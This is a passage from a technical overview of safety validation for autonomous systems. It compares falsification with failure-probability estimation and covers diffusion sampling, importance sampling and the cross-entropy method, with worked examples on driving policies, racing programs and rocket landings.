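Failures are too rare to provide training data at the start, so the method approaches them in rounds. It first draws disturbances from $P_0$, simulates them and trains the model on all of them. It also sets a cut-off, for example the median score. The model then generates new disturbances for a range of scores between the current cut-off and the failure threshold. The method simulates these to find their actual scores and uses the lowest part of the new batch to set a stricter cut-off. In these later rounds, the model trains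 only on runs that score below a cut-off, which are the more dangerous ones. The rounds continue until the cut-off reaches the failure threshold.

On the lunar lander, 67% of the resulting runs failed, and they came close to 88% of the reference failures. On a model of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, the runs came close to 98% of the reference failures, compared with 0.2% for adaptive stress testing with the same number of simulations.

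A search method can also find failures often but in the wrong proportions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which fits a simpler family of distributions to the failures. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method produced failures at least as often as the diffusion model, but it produced too few of two kinds of failure and far too many of a third, which was rare in the reference data.

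### A commercial truck planner

Warner and colleagues applied both methods to the commercial truck software and its merging scene. In their model, the noise in the other vehicle's perceived position grows with distance, and its standard deviation along the road is about 2 m at 50 m. They chose this noise as an upper limit that any acceptable sensor would have to meet, rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the modeled one. Torc Robotics, an autonomous-truck company that employs three of the authors, supported the work.

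| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The Monte Carlo runs of the commercial planner took 26 hours and produced no failures for the engineers to study. A simple textbook driving model collided in 40.1% of its Monte Carlo runs, so the commercial planner was much harder to make fail.

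Only the Monte Carlo runs drew their noise from the assumed distribution. In each of the other two batches, a trained model generated noise meant to cause collisions, so the rates of 94.6% and 3.1% measure how effectively those models caused them. When Warner and colleagues varied the settings of adaptive stress testing, the collision rate ranged from 3% to 100% with the same planner. The diffusion model had only 1,000 training runs because the simulator limited the total time, whereas the lunar lander experiment used 100,000. More training would probably raise the diffusion model's 3.1% without making the truck any more dangerous. To recover a failure probability, a tester would have to down-weight each collision by how much more often the method produced it than $P_0$ would, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

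Each log-probability indicates how plausible the noise in a run was, with values closer to zero meaning more likely noise. It is the sum, over the run's steps, of the logarithm of the noise's density. The gap of about 1,380 suggests that adaptive stress testing relied on far less likely sensor errors. If these are natural logarithms, the gap corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in density.

Run length complicates the comparison because every additional step lowers the total under this noise model. A run that lasts longer before the collision scores lower even if its noise is equally ordinary. The same problem affects a claim that the diffusion model's failures were about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs. The sum for a collision stops at the impact, while the sum for a safe run covers the whole simulation, so collisions look more likely than they should.

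The zero in the Monte Carlo row does say something about the failure probability. If the truck collided in 0.15% of runs, a batch of 2,000 would contain no collision about 5% of the time, since

$$(1 - 0.0015)^{2000} \approx 0.05.$$

At 95% confidence, the collision rate is therefore below about 0.15%, or one merge in 670. This limit applies only to that scene and noise model, and it is loose for a truck that meets merging traffic every day.

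The failures themselves are the more useful result for the engineers. The noise generator learned by adaptive stress testing also caused a collision in all 100 runs when the merging distance was 5 m longer, and in all 100 when it was 5 m shorter. Warner and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for much of the variation in a data set, to 300 of the failures. The failures fell into three groups. When the researchers fed each group's typical noise back into the simulator, it caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

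Part of the recovered pattern comes from the search method, though, so an engineer who took all of it as the truck's weakness would be partly misled. A collision in this scene requires the truck to perceive the other vehicle too far to the left, but the learner first pushed the estimate to the right for no useful reason.

### Predicting and repairing failures together

Repairing failures one at a time can create false confidence. An engineer fixes the failure the search found, repeats the same test and sees no collision, even though other failures remain. The repair may also introduce new ones. Dawson and Fan address this with a method that updates a set of predicted failures each time the design changes.

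Write $\phi$ for the design and $x$ for the conditions it meets. In terms of the safety measure, the method draws samples in proportion to

$$P_0(x)\,e^{-f(\phi,\,x)} \quad\text{for conditions}, \qquad q(\phi)\,e^{\bar f(\phi)} \quad\text{for designs},$$

where $q$ favours practical designs and $\bar f(\phi)$ is the design's average score on the current set of predicted failures. In each round the method samples new designs that cope better with those failures, picks the best one, and then samples new conditions that threaten it. The factor $e^{-f}$ favours dangerous conditions. If two conditions are equally likely and their scores differ by 2, the more dangerous one appears about seven times as often. Because severity affects the mix in this way, the share of samples in each failure mode is not its probability.

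Dawson and Fan compared the sampling method with domain randomisation, which improves a design's average performance over random conditions, and with an adversarial method. The adversarial method uses gradient descent, which makes small local improvements, to worsen the conditions and improve the design in turn. They tested each final design on 100,000 random conditions. For a swarm of drones in wind and a power grid with line failures, the designs from both other methods appeared to handle every predicted failure, but still had many bad outcomes in the random tests. Only the sampling method predicted the worst-case performance accurately.

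Repair also worked in a test on a real robot arm that had to push a bottle aside. The original policy didn't allow for uncertainty about the bottle's centre of mass and knocked the bottle over, but the repaired policy pushed it without tipping it. This is only one demonstration, and the search can find only failures that the simulator models. The search also needs a probability distribution over the conditions, which plain falsification doesn't.

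### Deciding which failures matter

A search that ignores probabilities may leave engineers with a list of rare failures and no way to tell which are urgent. Adaptive stress testing reduces the problem, but the likelihood of a single run still isn't enough to rank failure modes. Suppose one mode consists of a single sequence of disturbances with probability 10⁻⁶, and another consists of 1,000 sequences with probability 10⁻⁸ each. Although the first mode contains the most likely single failure, the second has a total probability of 10⁻⁵ and will occur ten times as often, so a team with time for one repair should fix the second.

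One reply is to generate many failures in the proportions in which they would really occur. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer do this by working backward from collisions to calculate $v(s)$, the probability of an eventual failure from each state $s$. They then choose each disturbance with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Suppose another driver has a 1% chance of speeding up, which would raise the probability of a collision to 50%, and that otherwise the probability is 0.5%. The overall probability is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or just under 1%. The driver speeds up in about half of all the runs that end in a collision, so the method makes the driver speed up half the time. If $v$ is exact, every generated run ends in a failure, and the common failures appear more often than the rare ones.

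The drawback is that someone has to calculate $v$. Each car in their simulation has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five cars have far too many to list. For five cars, the researchers solved the problem for pairs of cars and trained a neural network to combine the answers, so $v$ is approximate.

At the starting state, $v$ is the failure probability $p$, so a search that aims to rank its failures in this way is a form of estimation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that, conversely, a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds failures along the way and can pick out the most likely one. This holds when failures arise by chance and $P_0$ is available. When an opponent chooses the conditions, the plain search for the lowest $f$ remains the more relevant test.

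## The case for estimating how often a system fails

A failure probability lets us compare systems that can all fail. In three papers from 2018 to 2020, mostly about driverless cars, O'Kelly, Sinha, Norden and their co-authors argue for estimating this probability. They argue that in open surroundings, where designers do not control who or what a machine will encounter, how often and in what ways the machine fails matters more than whether it can fail.

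### Why a yes-or-no answer separates few systems

Sinha and colleagues start from the premise that some crash is always possible on a public road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues share this premise and respond with RSS, which narrows the requirement to crashes that the car causes. Sinha and colleagues keep the requirement broad. They argue that if anyone can easily show that a car can crash, a method that returns only "can fail" or "cannot fail" gives every car the same verdict, so a regulator cannot use it to choose between cars.

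A yes-or-no answer does separate systems if the requirement counts only some failures, as RSS does, or if the surroundings stay within known limits. Sinha and colleagues note that the safety-critical autonomous systems in service in 2020 worked in structured surroundings, where engineers could guarantee properties such as stability. Their argument applies to city streets and similar places, and to requirements that count every crash.

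Failure rates differ between systems, and many decisions depend on them. Human drivers crash too, so whether a driverless car is safer than a person is a question about rates. Sinha and colleagues cite Sparrow and Howard's argument that it will be wrong to hold back self-driving cars once they drive better than people. Telling when they do requires comparing the crash rates of both.

A legal requirement can also be stated as a rate. *ScenicProver* (2025), which describes a framework for checking systems with learned components, gives the example of a rule on automatic emergency braking. The car must stay at least x metres from the car in front in at least y% of cases, and the manufacturer must show this with confidence z. If y is 99.9, the rule sets a maximum failure probability of 0.1%, so a single failing run is not enough to show whether a car complies.

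Estimating how often failures occur also helps decide which to repair first. A plain search does not rank the failures it finds, and Norden and colleagues argue that the ones that most need attention look ordinary and occur more often than the exotic ones it often returns. They describe falsification as a search for the lowest safety score, whereas estimation has to find all the likely scenarios that score below an acceptable level. They set aside searches for the most likely failure because, they say, these need a white-box model. That claim is too strong, since Lee and colleagues had already run such a search with access only to random seeds.

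### Two controllers

Suppose controller A has one failure mode, which occurs with probability 10⁻³ per trip. Controller B has three, with probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, and no trip fails in more than one way. Both controllers fail verification. A thorough falsification search finds one failure mode in A and three in B, so an engineer who had only those results might well prefer A.

Comparing the probabilities reverses that judgement. B's total failure probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, so over a million trips B fails about 12 times and A fails about 1,000 times, or about 83 times as often.

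They also show which failure mode B's engineers should repair first. Repairing the most common mode removes 10 of every 12 failures (83%), provided the repair introduces no new ones. Repairing either of the others removes only 8%.

### The probability of a run in a closed loop

In the notation of O'Kelly and colleagues, the quantity to estimate is

$$p = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big),$$

where $X$ stands for everything random in a run. This compact form treats the run as a single draw, but in a closed loop the random events happen one after another, and each depends on what the system has done so far. Delecki and colleagues write out the probability density of a whole trajectory $\tau$ as a product over time:

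$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{p(x_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{disturbance}}\; \underbrace{p(o_t \mid s_t, x_t)}_{\text{observation}}\; \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, x_t)}_{\text{action}}\; \underbrace{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, x_t)}_{\text{motion}}.$$

Here $s_t$, $x_t$, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the state, disturbance, observation and action at step $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy. The failure probability adds up the density of all the failing trajectories:

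$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(\tau) \le \gamma\}\; p(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that doesn't.

Take a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and has two chances to see it. At the first, sun glare occurs with probability 0.01, and in glare the camera misses the vehicle with probability 0.2. The policy keeps its speed if the camera reports nothing, and brakes to a stop as soon as the vehicle appears. At the second chance, the glare persists with probability 0.5 and the camera, now closer, misses with probability 0.1. After a second miss it is too late to brake. If the camera never misses without glare, only one sequence of events leads to a crash, and

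$$p = (0.01 \times 0.2 \times 1 \times 1) \times (0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times 1) = 10^{-4}.$$

In each bracket the factors are the disturbance, the observation, the action and the resulting motion.

Now suppose a new policy drives more slowly, which gives the camera a third chance with the same probabilities as the second. This multiplies $p$ by 0.5 × 0.1, reducing it to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The car crashes a twentieth as often, even though the camera's error rates and the weather haven't changed.

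### What the failing runs show

Dividing by $p$ turns the density of the failing trajectories into a probability distribution of its own, the failure distribution:

$$p(\tau \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{f(\tau) \le \gamma\}\; p(\tau)}{p}.$$

In the distribution of runs given failure, safe runs have density zero. For the pendulum, where $p$ is 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, every failing run becomes about 51,000 times as likely as under normal conditions. The relative likelihood of any two failing runs stays the same, so common failures appear in a sample more often than rare ones. The share of the sample that belongs to one failure mode estimates that mode's share of $p$. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, call estimating this distribution a key step in validating autonomous systems.

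The test of OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, shows what engineers can learn from such a sample. Norden and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the conditions of the failing runs to two dimensions, and saw four clusters. One dimension mostly separated direct sunlight from rain, and the other separated low relative speeds from high. In sunlight the system sometimes failed to see the car ahead, and in rain it misjudged the lane boundaries.

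In one of the sunlight crashes, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported that it was very unsure where the car ahead was. Its best guess of that car's position had also shifted forward. The planning software relied on this guess without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one ahead. Neither part had failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

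Norden and colleagues also found that the median likelihood of the rain failures was twice that of the sunlight failures. This is weaker evidence about priorities than it looks, because the median describes a typical run in each cluster and leaves out how many such runs there are. An engineer needs to compare the share of correctly weighted failures in each cluster.

### Choices that change the number

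A failure probability refers to a particular test, and several choices in the test's design can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Two estimates are comparable only if these choices match.

The designers first decide what is random. In the survey by Corso and colleagues, the random part can be a sequence of disturbances, a set of fixed parameters or the starting conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues varied the starting positions, headings and speeds of six vehicles on a stretch of highway, along with the driving style of the five not under test. Anything the designers leave out stays fixed in every run, so failures that depend on it changing never appear. In a study of rocket landings, Sinha and colleagues mention both wind and engine performance as random influences, but only the wind varies in their simulation, so they estimate the chance of failure when the engines always perform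 as designed.

The safety measure $f$ and the threshold $\gamma$ matter as much. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision during a run and reported results at several thresholds. These are their estimates for one driving policy, from 1.3 million ordinary simulations:

| Threshold for time to collision | Estimated failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 |
| 0.15 s | 81 |
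| 0.19 s | 1,330 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 |

Raising the threshold by 0.06 s multiplies the estimate by 150, with the same car in the same traffic. None of these thresholds is the obvious choice, because the simulator measured time to collision from the centre of the car but stopped the run when the bodywork touched something. If the front bumper is 2.3 m ahead of the centre, a frontal crash at a closing speed of 10 m/s ends the run with 0.23 s left, so it doesn't count as a failure at any threshold in the table. O'Kelly and colleagues noticed that sideswipes scored lower than frontal or rear-end crashes and made up many of the dangerous events at small thresholds. An engineer who trusted the score could spend months on sideswipes because the simulator measured from the car's centre.

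A longer run gives a system more opportunities to fail. If each stretch of driving has failure probability $p$ and the stretches are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ stretches is $1-(1-p)^k$. A probability of 10⁻⁴ per ten seconds becomes about 3.5% per hour. Short runs also miss failures that take time to develop. The pendulum whose camera reads 0.2 rad too low in every frame passes its limit at the eighteenth step, so a test that stopped after 15 steps would record a safe run. Scaling up an estimate from short runs cannot account for such failures.

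The unit of a failure rate matters when people compare systems. Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 simulated runs, using a threshold of 0.1 s that counts some very near misses as failures. Each run lasted ten seconds at about 20 m/s, or 200 m, so the same rate is one failure in 2,000 km (1,250 miles, the figure they give) or in about 28 hours of driving.

Two systems can rank differently depending on whether failures are counted per hour or per kilometre. Suppose a city shuttle averages 36 km/h and fails once in 50 hours, and a highway car averages 108 km/h and fails once in 25 hours. The shuttle fails less often per hour, but it travels only 1,800 km between failures, while the car travels 2,700 km. A passenger making a fixed journey should compare failures per kilometre. Someone responsible for vehicles on the road all day may care more about failures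 per hour.

OpenPilot's rate per mile can also be mistaken for a rate over typical miles. It came from a single highway scene that always had five other vehicles in it, so it does not describe a mile on an empty road. The simulated system also lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have and the driver monitoring that switches the system off when the driver looks away.

Norden and colleagues could compare their estimate only with the disengagement rates that companies reported, which measure how often a human driver took over. Comma AI claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018, and Waymo claimed one per 11,000 miles. These figures cannot confirm or refute the estimate, because the companies had no common standard for when a driver should take over, and taking over is a different event from a near-collision.

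### Weighting failures by severity

The probability $p$ counts a scraped door and a fatal crash equally. OpenPilot's failures included both glancing collisions and high-impact ones, depending on the relative speed. One remedy is to give each failure mode an average cost and estimate the expected harm,

$$H = \sum_m p_m\, c_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of mode $m$ and $c_m$ is its average cost.

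Weighting failures by harm can reverse the ranking of the two controllers. Suppose A's only failure is a scraped bumper, with a harm of 1, and one of B's two rarest failure modes kills someone, with a harm of 10,000. B's other failures each have a harm of 1. The expected harm per trip is then 10⁻³ for A and slightly over 10⁻² for B, so B does about ten times as much harm as A. B's engineers should also repair the fatal mode first, although it accounts for only 8% of B's failures.

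Car makers already consider severity when they analyse hazards. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* explains that under the functional safety standard ISO 26262, they rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, then assign it one of four levels from A to D, with D the most stringent. These ratings are coarse categories, whereas calculating expected harm requires a number for how bad each outcome is. People will disagree about those numbers, particularly when an outcome is a death. An alternative is to report a separate probability for each level of severity and leave the weighting to the reader.

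### Two racing programs with almost the same average

In 2020, Sinha and colleagues tested whether failure probabilities reveal differences that average performance hides. They compared two programs for CarRacing, a video game in which a program uses images of the scene to steer a car around a randomly generated track. The car gains points for each new section of track it covers and loses points as time passes and for leaving the track. AttentionAgentRacer steers using a few patches it selects from each image. WorldModelRacer compresses each image and uses a model of what is likely to happen next.

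Over two million runs, AttentionAgentRacer averaged 903 points and WorldModelRacer 899, with standard deviations of 49 and 46. By convention, a program has solved the game if it averages 900 over 100 runs. Given these figures, AttentionAgentRacer would pass that test about 73% of the time and WorldModelRacer about 41%, so the test slightly favours AttentionAgentRacer and often gives both programs the same result.

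A run counted as a failure if it scored 150 or less, and the only random element was the shape of the track, which 24 numbers determine. AttentionAgentRacer had the higher average score but failed about 2.6 times as often as WorldModelRacer, with a failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The average could not have shown this, because a failure that loses 800 points and occurs once in 40,000 runs lowers the average by 0.02 points. Sinha and colleagues caution that two million runs still leave some uncertainty about the rates. But if each program was run two million times, the estimates correspond to about 50 and 19 failures, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

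Detecting the difference with fewer runs is hard. In 100,000 ordinary simulations, the first program would fail two or three times on average, and the second once. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes the same problem, that random testing may use almost all its runs on safe cases. Sinha and colleagues told the two programs apart with about 100,000 simulations by steering the simulations towards failures and correcting for the steering.

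The programs also failed in different ways. AttentionAgentRacer had two failure modes and WorldModelRacer had one, although the researchers used a looser threshold of 225 points for this analysis. Most failures occurred on tracks where the angle or distance changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next. The experiment shows that two systems can be nearly equal on average but differ clearly in their worst results. A low score in a game is a mild failure, though, and these results don't show which method would be safer in a real car.

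### Two rockets

The other comparison is between two designs for a rocket that lands upright on a pad. Stronger thrusters make a safe landing more likely but reduce the payload, so the designer has to decide how much thrust is enough. Sinha and colleagues simulated Rocket1, whose boosters could supply 15% of the main engine's thrust to correct its course, and Rocket2, whose boosters could supply 10%. They counted a landing more than 15 m from the centre of the pad as a failure. Only the wind was random, and they represented it with five random numbers for each of 20 seconds.

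The wind model includes normal distributions, which have no upper limit, so some sequence of gusts would blow any rocket with limited thrust off the pad. Without a limit on the wind, a verifier would have to reject both designs and every stronger one. An engineer could set a limit and ask for a proof within it, but choosing the limit already means deciding which winds are too unlikely to matter.

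Sinha and colleagues ran 50 million ordinary simulations of each rocket and estimated a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for Rocket1 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Rocket2, or about one failed landing in 43,000 and one in 4,200. Stronger boosters would be expected to reduce failures, and the estimates show by how much. Rocket1's boosters have 50% more thrust than Rocket2's, and it fails about a tenth as often. By these estimates, neither design meets the researchers' target of 10⁻⁵. Rocket1's failure probability is 2.3 times the target, so the engineers could consider a larger landing pad or a third design.

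Rocket2's failures were more concentrated. In a two-dimensional plot of the failing wind sequences, Rocket2's lay closer together than Rocket1's, and gusts at high and medium altitude dominated. An engineer who judged safety by the variety of failures would have picked the wrong rocket, just as with the two controllers. But the evidence for concentration comes from a two-dimensional projection of 100-dimensional data, and another projection might look different.

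### How far an estimate is more informative

Sinha and colleagues write that verification and falsification provide less information than estimation, because they return only whether a system satisfies its specification. This is fair when comparing two cars that can both crash, but too strong in general. A falsification search also returns a failing run, and a proof shows that the failure probability $p$ is zero under *every* distribution confined to the proof's conditions, whereas an estimate applies to one distribution. No finite number of simulations can show that $p$ is exactly zero.

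A proof can even help with the estimate. If it covers a set of conditions $S$, every failure must lie outside $S$, so

$$p = P_0(X \notin S)\; P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma \mid X \notin S\big) \;\le\; P_0(X \notin S).$$

In the MountainCar test, the proof covered only cars that start at rest, a case with probability zero, so it showed only that the failure probability $p \le 1$. If engineers could prove the same result for starting speeds up to three standard deviations, only 0.27% of starts would fall outside the proof, and $p$ could be at most 0.0027. They could then run all their simulations on that 0.27%. The measured rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ would mean that about one in 170 of those starts fails, compared with one in 62,500 overall, so a few thousand runs would be enough to estimate it. Such a proof is possible only if every failing start has a speed beyond three standard deviations.

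Recent work combines the two kinds of evidence more systematically. *ScenicProver* splits a car's braking system into components, each with a contract that states what it guarantees. Engineers can then prove some contracts and test others, which gives a stronger result for the example system than testing the whole system alone. *IDDMBSE* (2026) proposes a single assurance argument that draws on proofs, test statistics and monitoring during operation. It argues that formal models quickly lose fidelity, testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone cannot constrain the design.

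An estimate offers little protection against a deliberate opponent, because the opponent does not draw conditions from $P_0$. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues expect malicious actors to have little interest in their method, because an attacker needs only one failure that works and does not need to know how often it occurs.

The estimate depends most heavily on the base distribution $P_0$. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the failure probability is meaningful only if researchers can estimate this distribution. Norden and colleagues add that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic rendering or unrealistic models of human behaviour. Sinha and colleagues assume that $P_0$ is known, and warn that a gap between it and real conditions could lead to overconfidence.

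An error in $P_0$ matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose controller B's most common failure occurs only in dense fog, and such fog is ten times as common as the engineers assumed. B's failure probability rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, but A, at 10⁻³, is still about ten times as likely to fail. The racing programs, by contrast, differ by only a factor of 2.6 and fail on different kinds of track, so a moderate change in the mix of tracks could reverse their ranking.

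Stronger winds would make both rockets fail more often, and the one with stronger boosters would very probably remain safer. But Rocket1's apparent failure to meet the 10⁻⁵ target could be due entirely to a wind model that makes strong gusts two or three times too common, and more simulations under the same model would not reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their search still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when $P_0$ is inaccurate. Engineers can then study those runs as they would the results of falsification, but they can no longer trust the ranking.

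## How very small failure probabilities are computed

Given an environment distribution $P_0$ and a definition of failure, the simplest way to estimate how often a system fails is to draw runs from $P_0$ and count the failures. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and it needs more runs as failures become rarer. The other methods make the simulator produce failures more often than they would occur under $P_0$, then correct the estimate for the difference.

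### What counting failures costs

In Monte Carlo estimation, each run contributes 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from $N$ runs is the average,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)\le\gamma\}.$$

A single contribution has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $N$ independent runs has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error,

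$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The relative error depends only on the expected number of failures, $pN$. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, and 1% requires about 10,000. For the pendulum, with $p$ = 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, reaching 10% takes about 5.1 million runs. At $p$ = 10⁻⁹, it takes 100 billion.

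Slow simulators make this worse. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, each run of the CarRacing game took up to a minute. At a minute per run, one processor would need 20 years to measure WorldModelRacer's failure probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ to within 10%.

A Monte Carlo estimate from too few runs is close to useless. Delecki and colleagues simulated the pendulum 50,000 times, which should produce one fall on average. Some batches of that size contain no falls and give an estimate of zero. Over ten trials, the estimate differed from the true value by an average of 81%.

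Monte Carlo also has strengths. It is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average, and testers can spread the runs over as many processors as they have. The formula for $N$ does not include the number of random inputs, so a simulation with 1,200 inputs needs no more runs than one with 20.

### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal distribution $q$ in which failures are more common. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral that defines $p$:

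$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p_0(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, which a tester can estimate with

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)\le\gamma\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is small for a run that the proposal makes much more common than it really is.

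Suppose fog occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, and a car crashes on a tenth of foggy trips and never in clear weather. The failure probability is 10⁻⁴. A tester simulates 1,000 trips with fog on half of them and sees about 50 crashes. Each crash has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 10⁻⁴. Its relative error is about 14%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 526,000 trips to achieve the same relative error.

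The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself, $q^*(x) = \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p_0(x)/p$. Every run drawn from it fails, and every weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(x)/p} = p.$$

The average of any number of these weights is $p$, so the estimate has no variance. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give this proof and point out that a single run would be enough. But the formula for $q^*$ contains $p$, which the tester is trying to find, so practical methods look for a proposal close to $q^*$.

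Importance sampling with a poor proposal distribution can be less accurate than plain Monte Carlo. Suppose 99.9% of real trips are in clear weather, but the tester puts fog on 999 of every 1,000 simulated trips. Each clear trip then has a weight of 0.999/0.001 = 999. If the car can also crash in clear weather, one such crash in a batch of 1,000 trips would raise the estimated failure probability to nearly 100%. Most batches would contain no clear-weather crash and give an estimate that is too low. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every possible failure, but it may take a huge number of runs for the errors to average out.

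### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal within a family that the tester chooses beforehand, such as normal distributions with different means. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which is $P_0$ at the start, and compute $f$ for each.
2. Set a temporary threshold that the most dangerous runs meet, for example the lowest 10% of scores. If this is already below $\gamma$, use $\gamma$.
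3. Give each run that meets the threshold the weight $p_0/q$, where $q$ is the current proposal.
4. Choose the member of the family that assigns the highest average log-density to these weighted runs. This becomes the next proposal.
5. When the rounds are over, draw a new batch from the chosen proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

The fourth step minimises the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the proposal fits the dangerous runs.

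Suppose a drone crashes when a gust is at least 4 standard deviations above average. Gusts follow a normal distribution, so the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The proposals are normal distributions with the same spread as the gusts and a movable centre. For these proposals, the fourth step moves the centre to the weighted average of the dangerous gusts.

With large batches, the strongest 10% of gusts in the first round exceed 1.28 and average 1.75, so the next proposal is centred at 1.75. In the second round, the strongest 10% exceed 3.04 and have a weighted average of 3.32. In the third, more than 10% of the gusts exceed 4, so the real threshold of 4 applies, and the centre moves to 4.23. The drone crashes in 59% of the runs from this last proposal. A thousand of these runs give a relative error of about 7%. Monte Carlo would need about seven million runs to achieve the same error.

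This example has one random input and one way to fail. With many inputs, a family that fits the failures is harder to find, and the weights become more erratic.

### The 2018 highway test

O'Kelly and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method on their six-vehicle highway scene, which has about 500 random inputs. Of these, 404 are the weights in the last layer of a network that imitates human drivers, and they set the other vehicles' driving style. To keep the driving plausible and the importance weights manageable, the researchers let the search shift the mean of each of these 404 inputs by at most 0.01.

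The main test subject was an end-to-end driving network, which turns camera images and lidar readings directly into driving commands. Its simulations were about 15 times slower than those of a simpler policy that relied mainly on lidar, so the researchers tuned the method on the lidar policy first. These are some of their results:

| Policy and threshold for time to collision | Method | Runs for the estimate | Failures per million runs | Standard error |
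|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Monte Carlo | 1,300,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 20 | 14 |
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 20 | 9 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | Monte Carlo | 50,000 | 113 | 46 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | Cross-entropy | 50,000 | 59 | 18 |
| Camera, 0.25 s | Monte Carlo | 50,000 | 675 | 113 |
| Camera, 0.25 s | Cross-entropy | 50,000 | 452 | 135 |

Under the proposal distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues report that this accelerated the evaluation by 2 to 20 times. That figure is the increase in dangerous runs. The reduction in the number of runs needed is smaller, because the runs are weighted unequally. For the lidar policy, the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. For the camera policy at the 0.25 s threshold, the cross-entropy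 estimate had a larger standard error than plain Monte Carlo.

The comparison also leaves out the runs used to train the proposal. Training took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for the lidar policy, or 500,000 in total. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the 0.14 s threshold, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The camera policy needed 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, so most of the saving remains at 0.22 s.

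For the camera policy, the cross-entropy estimates were below the Monte Carlo estimates at all four thresholds. At 0.24 s, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 per million and the Monte Carlo estimate was 432, with standard errors of 31 and 90. That gap is large for chance alone to explain. O'Kelly and colleagues call the cross-entropy results better calibrated, but had no long Monte Carlo run of the camera policy to check them against. The test shows that the method can handle a complete driving system with a camera, but the measured saving is modest.

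### Proposals that respond to the current state

A proposal for a whole run has to cover every disturbance in it, and small changes to each one compound because the weight is a product of many ratios. If a proposal shifts each of the pendulum's 20 pushes by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight rises from 1, its value when the proposal equals $P_0$, to $e^{20/4}$, or about 148. For the F-16 model, with 1,200 random inputs, the same shift gives $e^{300}$, or about 10¹³⁰. A few very large weights would then dominate any estimate.

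A shift of the same size and direction at every step is also a poor way to topple a pendulum. It makes more sense to push right when the rod leans right and left when it leans left. Delecki and colleagues therefore use a proposal $q(x_t \mid s_t)$ that depends on the current state. The system's observations, actions and motion follow the same rules as before, so those factors appear in both the true density of a trajectory and its density under the proposal. They cancel, which leaves

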